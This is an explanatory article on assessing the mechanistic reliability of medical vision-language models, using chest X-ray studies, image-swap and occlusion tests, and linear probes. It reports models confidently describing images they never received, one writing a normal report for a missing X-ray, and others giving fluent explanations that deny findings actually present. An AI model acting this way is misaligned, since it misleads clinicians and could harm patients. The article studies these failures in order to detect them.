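# Mechanistic reliability of medical vision-language models and how to assess it

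## What is a medical vision-language model, and what can be examined inside it?

A medical vision-language model (medical VLM) is a neural network that takes a medical image and text and produces an answer, a written report, or a score for how well the image and text match. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT scan, a photograph of skin or a stained tissue sample. *Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, divides the uses into discriminative tasks (diagnosis, outlining a tumour, locating a lesion) and generative tasks such as report writing. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Lin, Xu and Qin, 2025) lists eleven tasks. Most research on the models' internals concerns classification (deciding whether a finding is present), visual question answering (answering a question about the image) or report generation.

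A doctor who reads a model's answer, such as "No", sees only the last step of a long computation, and whether to rely on that answer depends partly on the earlier steps. Researchers can record and alter those steps if developers publish the model's weights (its learned numbers). They cannot do this with closed models such as GPT-4. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or image encoder. The evidence therefore comes mainly from open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, mostly in preprints and mostly on chest X-rays.

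### One X-ray and one question

In this section's example, MedGemma 4B receives a frontal chest X-ray and the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse). Google built MedGemma 4B on its general-purpose model Gemma 3 and, according to Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the architecture follows Gemma 3. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) give the dimensions in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*.

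Software first resizes the film to 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters, then divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch at the edge of the lung contains some information about the rest of the film.

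The connector then converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In Gemma 3, it averages the vectors in each block of 4 × 4 patches, leaving 256 vectors, and multiplies each by a learned matrix to give it the 2,560 numbers the language model requires. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the results "soft tokens". They take up places in the input as words do, but match no entry in the vocabulary. Each represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, which is coarse for this question. In SIIM-ACR, a dataset of 12,047 chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax, the median outlined area is 0.8% of the image, or about two tokens.

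A tokenizer splits the question into tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and the model looks up a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token. The image and text tokens then pass through the language model's 34 layers as one sequence.

In those layers, every image token can draw on every other image token, but a text token can draw only on itself and what comes before it, and an image token cannot draw on text that follows the image. So if the question comes after the X-ray, the vectors at the image positions are the same whether the question concerns a pneumothorax or a broken rib, and any question-specific use of the image has to happen at the text positions. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same restriction for medical models generally. The restriction is a design choice. In *PaliGemma* (2024), an earlier Google model, image tokens can draw on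 the question too.

At the end of the prompt, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, including "Yes" and "No", as a possible next token. It uses these scores to choose one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The description also holds for MedGemma 1.5, which keeps the architecture and adds training on CT and MRI volumes, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). It doesn't hold for some newer models, such as Gemma 4 12B, which feeds pixel patches to the language model without a vision encoder, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes.

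### The residual stream and attention heads

Each token has its own running vector, which each layer changes only by computing something from it and adding the result back. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A hidden state is the vector's value for one token at one layer.

Every layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention step and once from its feed-forward step. For Gemma 3, Gu and colleagues write each addition as

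$$y = x + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{post}}\big(f(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{pre}}(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the vector before the step, $y$ is the vector after it, and $f$ is the attention or feed-forward computation. Each Norm rescales a vector to a standard size and then applies learned weights. Each of the 34 layers makes two additions, so the final vector at the last position is its starting value plus 68 others. For the image tokens alone, the hidden states of one X-ray contain about 22 million numbers (256 tokens × 34 layers × 2,560 numbers per vector), and none is labeled with what it represents.

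The feed-forward step works on each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. MedGemma 4B does this with eight attention heads per layer, 272 in all. For example, a head working at the question mark gives a weight to every token it can draw on, and the weights sum to one. It then computes a vector from each of those tokens, takes the weighted average, and adds the result to the stream at the question mark. If most of the weight falls on the tokens at the top of the left lung, most of what the head adds comes from there.

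Anthropic's framework treats the attention heads in a layer as separate contributors whose outputs add up. This is not quite accurate for Gemma 3, where the second normalisation acts on the combined output of the eight heads, so removing one head changes the scale of the other seven. Anyone who reports the contribution of a single head in such a model has to say how they handled this rescaling.

### The answer margin

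The model normalises the final vector and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 3.5. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 33.12. If the exponentials of all other vocabulary entries add up to 10, then P(Yes) is 7.39 / 50.51, or 0.146, and P(No) is 0.656. Leaving out the other entries gives a normalised P(Yes) of 7.39 / 40.51, or 0.18. The answer margin, "Yes" minus "No", is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. This equals log P(Yes) − log P(No), whatever the other entries score.

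Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, compute both quantities at the first token of the answer, after a prompt that tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No". They add the probabilities of differently capitalised spellings of each word. A negative margin in this direction means that the model leans towards "no", and zero means that it favours neither answer. Other work may subtract the other way round, or take the correct answer minus the wrong one, so readers need to know the direction to interpret a margin.

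The margin shows effects that are too small to change the printed answer. If a change to one head moves the margin from −1.5 to −0.5, the normalised P(Yes) rises from 0.18 to 0.38, but the answer is still "No", so a count of changed answers would record nothing. Probabilities can understate an effect because they flatten near 0 and 1. A move from −6 to −5 is just as large in margin, but it raises P(Yes) only from 0.002 to 0.007.

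The margin is also mathematically convenient. It is a dot product with the final vector, which is the sum of the starting vector and 68 additions, so once the scale of the last normalisation is fixed, the margin splits into one share for the starting vector and one for each addition. These shares count only direct effects, so they leave out any influence an early layer has by changing what later layers compute. A written report is even harder to analyse because it consists of hundreds of successive token choices and has no single margin.

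### Generative and contrastive models

MedGemma is a generative model: it writes text. So are Lingshu, HuatuoGPT-Vision, Hulu-Med and MAIRA-2, the last of which is Microsoft's model for writing chest X-ray reports. Zhu and colleagues list the parts of the first four families:

| Model | Versions (billions of parameters) | Vision encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4, 27 | MedSigLIP | Gemma 3 |
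| Lingshu | 7, 32 | from Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 7 | from Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 34 | CLIP | Yi-1.5 |
| Hulu-Med | 4, 7, 14, 32 | SigLIP, modified | Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 |

Lingshu-7B and the 7B version of HuatuoGPT-Vision are useful to compare because both start from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A difference in their behaviour must therefore come from their medical training rather than their architecture.

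Contrastive models have one encoder for images and one for text, and they do not generate text. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and moves the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. BiomedCLIP was trained this way on 15 million figures and captions from PubMed articles, according to *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (Takeda and Sakai, 2026). MedCLIP is a similar model that can also learn from unpaired medical images and texts.

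To use such a model for the pneumothorax question, one has to rewrite the question as candidate descriptions, such as "pneumothorax" and "normal chest X-ray", and check which is more similar to the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes this procedure for MedSigLIP, with class names as the candidates. The model combines image and text only in that final similarity score. Researchers can study the hidden states inside each encoder, but no layer processes the question using information from the image.

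The two families overlap, though. According to *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually train a contrastive model, discard its text encoder and project the image features into a language model. XrayGPT reuses MedCLIP's image encoder in this way, and MedGemma reuses MedSigLIP's. Google made MedSigLIP by further training a general encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of those pairs contained patches of tissue slides, and the remaining 635,000 or so covered all other image types, including chest X-rays.

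### The datasets and their labels

A handful of datasets recur throughout the field, and the origin of their labels limits what any test on them can show.

ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels were extracted from radiology reports and were not checked against each image. Luke Oakden-Rayner's 2020 audit found that some images labeled "pneumothorax" were taken after doctors had drained the air around the lung, with the chest tube still in place. A model could match these labels by detecting the tube.

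MIMIC-CXR pairs chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with the radiologists' reports. Software extracts the standard labels from the reports, and some labels are "uncertain" or missing. Test sets handle these values differently. The *MedGemma Technical Report* uses two versions whose scores are not comparable. In one, radiologists reviewed the labels, and uncertain and missing cases are excluded. The other keeps the original labels and counts those cases as negative.

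PadChest comes from a hospital in Spain. Physicians labelled some of its reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest. VQA-RAD and SLAKE are smaller and consist of questions and answers about radiology images. Clinicians wrote the questions and answers in VQA-RAD, and physicians annotated SLAKE, which is available in English and Chinese. Some images appear in both the training and test sets of VQA-RAD's original split, so Google used a different split.

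A model may also have been trained on the datasets used to test it. MedGemma's training data include parts of MIMIC-CXR, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but its developers list ChestX-ray14 as unseen. Labels taken from reports record what a radiologist chose to write, perhaps with access to the patient's history or an earlier scan. Some apparent model errors on these datasets are actually errors or omissions in the labels.

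### Mechanistic reliability

As a working definition, mechanistic reliability is the extent to which a model's answers come from an internal process that uses the relevant image evidence and keeps working when irrelevant conditions change. For a pneumothorax, the relevant evidence is mainly the thin line of the lung's edge and the empty dark space beyond it. The wording of the question and the lettering in the corner of the film are irrelevant. Some features are harder to classify, such as a chest tube, which indicates that the patient probably had a pneumothorax but is poor evidence that air is still there. Assessing mechanistic reliability therefore depends on a clinical judgement about which evidence should count.

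Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is different from mechanistic reliability. A model that detects chest tubes rather than collapsed lungs would score fairly well on some collections of pneumothorax films. Takeda and Sakai make the general point that measures such as accuracy may hide whether a model has captured the lesion or a spurious correlate of it. A model may also use the right part of the lung and still be wrong, because the collapse is too small for its 256 tokens to capture.

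Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A model that ignored the image and always gave "Yes" a probability of 50% would be perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative films. Robustness means that the output stays the same under changes that should not matter, which is also true of a model that answers "No" to everything. Poor robustness is more informative than good robustness, because an answer that flips when someone rewords the question comes from an unreliable process.

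Researchers study the process itself by reading hidden states, intervening on them and decomposing them. To read hidden states, they test whether the states carry a given piece of information, usually with a small trained classifier called a probe. To intervene, they change hidden states while the model runs and measure the effect on the answer, for instance by copying in a value from a run on another X-ray (activation patching). To decompose a hidden state, they rewrite it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, typically with a sparse autoencoder, hoping that each direction corresponds to something a clinician would recognise.

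## Why is a correct answer not enough to show reliability?

MedGemma-27B, a 2025 model that accepts images, correctly answered 91.8% of 452 questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a control test. Each question asked whether a named finding was present, and the correct answer was always "Yes". Without an image, MedGemma-27B answers "Yes" to 92.6% of such questions, so it was bound to do well. On another 1,400 questions, 650 with the answer "Yes" and 750 with "No", it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "No".

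This tendency to answer from the wording and from learned text statistics is called a language prior, and it can be much subtler than a habit of saying "Yes". In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model from September 2024, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had trained on questions from the same benchmark, the result is weak evidence about radiologists' ability, but it shows that the questions and answer options contain enough regularities to put a model with no vision at the top of the ranking.

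To test whether a model uses the image or guesses, researchers ask the same question but remove the image, replace it with noise, swap it for another patient's, or cover the part that shows the disease.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to remove the image and count the correct answers again. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this in the first of six stress tests, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini (all 2025), and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 (both 2024). Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. These questions come with a short case history, and a good doctor might also answer many of them correctly from the history alone.

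The second stress test therefore used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4o dropped from 46.3% to 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the image is missing, but it lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

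Two further tests changed the answer options to find out where GPT-5's extra 17.7 points came from. Replacing the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images step by step, to 20.0% once all four were replaced. The correct option was on the list throughout, so GPT-5 must have been getting information from the original wrong options. With images, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Shuffling the order of the options gave weaker evidence, because the changes in accuracy were too small to support much of a conclusion in either direction. Without images, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly, which the study attributes to reliance on answer positions. With images, it answered 8 more correctly, which the study says may be random variation.

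Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all 2025) on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images and guesses at random without them would score about 50%, which is still 62.5% of its original accuracy.

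The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Luck accounts for part of this result. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones where the text misleads, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from chance. The study treats the cleaned scores as relative rather than absolute.

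Models can also describe an image they never received, so a failed upload inside hospital software could produce a normal report. Asadi and colleagues sent 200 questions about images, with no image attached, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90–100% of the time. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that was not attached, GPT-5 wrote a structured report with no acute abnormality. The percentages come from tests through the programming interfaces, and the models flagged the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces.

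None of this shows how a model answers when it has an X-ray. In the chest-radiography study, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same noise image or with a photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models, which use X-rays according to the swap test described below, then said "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. The 25.1–41.3% of correct answers that they kept were those that had already been "No". A model with 60 correct "Yes" answers and 40 correct "No" answers would keep 40% of them if it defaulted to "No" without a usable image. That percentage depends only on the mix of answers.

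The models' default responses varied when they were given no image. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding, while MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4% of its correct answers, Qwen3-VL-32B 64.3% and Mistral-Small-4-119B 86.0%. Removing the image is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses images, though it is a good test of whether a benchmark needs them.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

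A swap avoids much of this problem because the model still receives an ordinary X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues built their study around swaps and ran them on eight open systems between May and September 2026. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions in the full set, 1,852 ask whether a finding is present. The rest ask whether a sentence from a report, often with a planted error, accurately describes the X-ray.

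For each question about a finding, the researchers made two swaps. One used another patient's X-ray with the same label, so the correct answer stayed the same. The other used an X-ray with the opposite label, so the correct answer reversed. They looked only at questions the system had answered correctly with the original film, and subtracted one rate of change from the other:

$$\text{swap premium} = \text{share changed}_{\text{opposite label}} - \text{share changed}_{\text{same label}}$$

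A perfect reader would score 100. A system that always says "Yes" scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0 on average. The table gives results in percent and the premium in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on "Yes" questions and the accuracy on "No" questions, so always giving the same answer scores 50. It is measured here on the 1,976 questions that need the image.

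| System (year) | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (2026) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (2026) | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (2026) | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (2024) | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
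| MedGemma-27B, no image (2025) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, no image (2025) | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO, image only (2024) | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

(RAD-DINO is an image encoder. The researchers added a simple classifier for each finding, and it answered only the questions about findings. Some premiums differ slightly from the subtraction because a few questions went unanswered under one of the swaps.)

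LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that receives the image, output "Yes" for every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Both scored below MedGemma-27B, which received no images.

Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and RAD-DINO do use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after the correct answer reversed. The results varied widely between findings. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four systems changed 66.7–91.6% of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), three of them changed only 2.3–5.7%. All eight systems behaved the same way on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital.

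A high swap premium doesn't show that the model uses the disease itself. The swapped films match the original only on the label for one finding, so the patient, the other diseases and any tubes or wires may differ too. A model that detected chest drains could pass this test for pneumothorax. Lotfinia and colleagues checked one such difference, the view from which the film was taken, and the premiums of the four systems stayed well above zero. X-rays edited to differ only in the finding would be a cleaner test.

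An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the image or may have used it and missed the finding. The language models in this study received films of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, the median pneumothorax outline in SIIM-ACR would cover an area of about 20 × 20 pixels.

Gu, Fu and colleagues also made a swap in their fifth stress test, replacing the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers conclude that the leading models rely on memorised pairings of image and answer rather than interpreting the image.

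GPT-5 still followed the image on at least 35% of the questions, because its scores on the two versions add up to 135%. A model that answered from the text alone would give the same answer to both versions of a question. That answer could be right for only one version, so the model's two scores could not add up to more than 100%. Memorised images could explain the drop in GPT-5's score, but the study acknowledges that the replacement images may also have been harder.

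### Covering the marked region

Swaps test whether a model uses the image, but not which part it uses. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on 452 cases from MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around the evidence for a finding. They blacked out the box in each case and measured how often a correct answer changed. The share of correct answers that changed was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma-4-26B, 17.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 6.3% for RAD-DINO.

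The unusual black rectangle may itself cause some of these changes, so the researchers also placed one of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This control rectangle changed 9.6–15.3% of the three multimodal models' correct answers. With these changes subtracted, covering the marked region had an effect of 19.8 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B, 18.2 for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

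The models may have looked at the disease even for the other two thirds or more of their correct answers, which did not change. RAD-DINO receives only the image, with no question, yet it changed fewer answers than any of the three. An answer can stay the same because the finding extends beyond its box, affects both lungs or has a second box that stays visible. The boxes are also imperfect. Two radiologists who checked 120 of them judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

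For comparison, two radiologists, with eight and ten years of experience, read 100 of these X-rays with and without the rectangles. They were told to use their best judgement if a rectangle hid the region they needed. Covering the marked region changed 38.4% of the first radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the second's. On the same X-rays, it changed 20.5–27.7% of the three multimodal models' correct answers, a range between the two radiologists' results. There is no agreed figure for how many answers a sound reader should change, so this test is better at showing that a region matters than at showing that it doesn't.

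The radiologists were clearly better at the task itself. On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, they scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored 50.0–73.0%. The four systems that use the image answered "Yes" for 40–49% of the X-rays without the finding. Part of the gap may come from resolution, because the radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels.

A third radiologist joined them for a harder set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding. The three scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time. Anyone who claims that a model beats radiologists should therefore also report results on X-rays without the finding.

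### Can confidence identify the answers that depend on the image?

If a model were more confident when its answer depended on the lesion, a hospital could discard the less confident answers. Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer. They compared it between "grounded" correct answers, which changed when the marked region was covered, and "ungrounded" correct answers, which did not.

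| System | Mean confidence, grounded (%) | Mean confidence, ungrounded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| RAD-DINO | 68.7 | 91.2 |

Confidence was lower on the grounded answers in every case, though the study did not test the differences statistically. This is roughly what one would expect from the answer margin. When "Yes" scores only slightly higher than "No", a small loss of evidence can reverse the answer, so the answers that change tend to be the less confident ones. The pattern is therefore not evidence that the models are most confident when they guess. But a confidence threshold would discard grounded answers first, and it wouldn't reliably catch errors, since the systems' mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%.

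### Training a model to depend on the image

If models answer from the text because training rewards only correct answers, developers could reward dependence on the image as well. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried this in July 2026 with CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025). During training, they paired each image with a "hard negative", a very similar image with a different label. The reward was

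$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes with the hard negative}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that stayed the same earned 1, and a correct answer that changed earned 1.5. A wrong answer that changed still earned 0.5.

The method may reward mistakes because, as described, it requires the two images to have different labels but does not require those labels to answer the same question. For example, one image may come with "Is this a CT scan?" (yes) and the other with "Is there a tumour?" (no). If both images are CT scans, the correct answer to the first question is "yes" for both, and the reward would favour a mistake.

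To evaluate CORAL, the researchers asked 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the real image, a grey image, an image cut into patches and shuffled, no image, and a hard negative. The main results, in percent, were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Correct with the shuffled image | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Correct with no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
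| Same answer with real and shuffled image | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Wrong with real image, right with shuffled | 14.0 | 6.0 |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), though the training images came from three of the four test benchmarks. The study calls the last row the visual hallucination rate and presents its decrease as improved grounding.

The rest of the table suggests that CORAL does not depend more on the image than the original model does. CORAL gave the same answer to real and shuffled images more often, which the study reports as an unfavourable result, and its accuracy without any image rose by 16 points. The table also implies that the share of questions answered correctly with the real image but wrongly with the shuffled one, the reverse of the last row, fell from about 27% to 22.5%. Shuffling the images therefore changed CORAL's answers less in both directions.

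A comparison model in the same study scored 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without it, even though its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on about 23,000 medical questions with images. Training a model with images therefore does not ensure that its correct answers will depend on them.

Zafar and colleagues also report that replacing the image with a similar one lowered the scores of four related models by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. This fits the idea that medical answers depend less on the image. However, medical images of the same type look very alike, so the correct answer may often have been the same for both images.

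### Is it worth looking inside the model?

Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and it outputs "No" when a small one is present. The vision encoder may never have represented the line at the lung's edge. The connector may have lost it when averaging neighbouring patches. Or the information may have reached the language model and had no effect on the answer. In all three cases, the model could output "No" for the original film, for a film without a pneumothorax, and for the original with the lesion covered. Output tests would therefore detect the failure but would not show which of the three caused it.

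The right repair depends on why the model missed the finding. If the encoder lost it, the model needs a better encoder or a higher resolution, and no change to the language model will help. If the finding is there but unused, retraining the encoder would waste money. An audit of missed pneumothoraces uses the hidden states to tell these cases apart, and work on PSF-Med, a set of reworded medical questions, looks for an internal cause of answers that change with the wording. CORAL, which lacked such information, rewarded a change in behaviour and got a better score, but the outputs could not show what had changed inside the model.

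Examining a model's internals could also test explanations that are still guesses. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it received the same question without being told this. They infer that the model has two different ways of operating. But in the first case the model was also asked to explain its choice, which could have affected its score. The researchers call for work on internal representations to settle the matter.

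Some of this work exists for general-purpose models. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an experiment on LLaVA in which removing the image tokens for an object lowered the model's accuracy at identifying that object by more than 70%. They suggest applying the same methods to the models they studied.

There is a strong case, however, for testing models only through their inputs and outputs. The swaps and occlusions in the chest-radiography study required a few thousand extra runs per system. The swaps need only image labels and a way to query the model, so they work on closed products, whose internals hospitals and regulators usually never see. They also measure the answer that reaches the doctor and may affect the patient. A hospital can reject a model that answers "Yes" for every X-ray without knowing what its attention heads do.

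Some repairs don't require internal access either. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of a heart-imaging system in which a controlling program compared the models' answers with the answers they gave when the question was reworded or the image was removed. They report that this stopped the models from describing missing images and preserved diagnostic accuracy. It works because the correct response to a missing image, which is to ask for it, is known in advance. Such checks can flag a doubtful answer about a real X-ray, but they can't recover a pneumothorax that the encoder failed to represent.

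For someone deciding whether to buy or approve a model, output tests should come first, and a bad enough result is reason to reject it. The case for internal analysis is strongest for developers who can change the model and need to know where to start. They still have to test the outputs afterwards, because the model may not use the information that a probe reads from a hidden state. If the component they identify is at fault, repairing it should make the model's answers follow the swapped X-rays more closely while keeping its correct answers correct.

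## When a model misses a finding, is the finding absent from its internal states?

When a model misses a pneumothorax, its hidden states may lack information about the finding, or they may contain information that doesn't change the answer. Researchers usually try to tell these cases apart with a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the X-ray shows the finding. If the probe works on new patients, the hidden state contains information that correlates with the finding, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the model may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

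### How a linear probe works

Take MedGemma 4B and the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" A researcher runs the model on several hundred labelled X-rays and saves one hidden state for each, always from the same layer and position. The usual position is the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its answer there. Each X-ray then has a vector $h$ of 2,560 numbers and a label, 1 or 0. The researcher fits a logistic regression,

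$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a pneumothorax, $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for positive films and low for negative ones. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The researcher must then test the probe on patients whose films were not used to fit it, because a probe with 2,561 adjustable values can almost always separate a few hundred films perfectly, whatever their labels. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the patients into five groups, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been used once for testing. Dividing by patient rather than by film stops the probe from scoring well by recognising patients whose other films were used to fit it.

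As a further check, the researcher shuffles the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. Performance on the held-out patients should then be at chance. If it is better, information is leaking from the test data into the fitting.

Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive film scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive films score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative films score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive film scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so even a model that always answers "No" can have an AUC above 0.5 if it tends to give "Yes" a higher score on positive films than on negative ones.

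A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, a hidden state might reveal which hospital took the film even if the hospital has no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### Two models that missed every pneumothorax

Kale and Bajwa combined output tests with probes in an audit of five open models. They drew 72 ChestX-ray14 films for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (present or absent). This gave 6,048 yes-or-no questions, with 432 positive and 432 negative films for each finding. The table shows the percentage of positive films that each of four models detected. The fifth, MedVLM-R1, answered "No" to 98.6% of all questions.

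| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Infiltration | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0 | 0 |

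HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "No" for all 432 pneumothoraces, often with a fluent explanation. HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote that the lung fields were "well-expanded". Qwen2.5-VL described the sign of a collapsed lung and then wrote that the sign was absent.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen2.5-VL never answered "Yes" under any of four prompts, and it detected none of 100 positive films at their original resolution of 1,024 pixels. Both models could answer "Yes", since they recognised chest X-rays and ribcages. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did little better, detecting only 19 of the 432. On SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both 7B models again detected none of 432, including the 144 largest. Lingshu detected 86.1% of these 432, with false alarms on 25.0% of the negative films, and MedGemma detected 47.0%, with false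 alarms on 4.9%.

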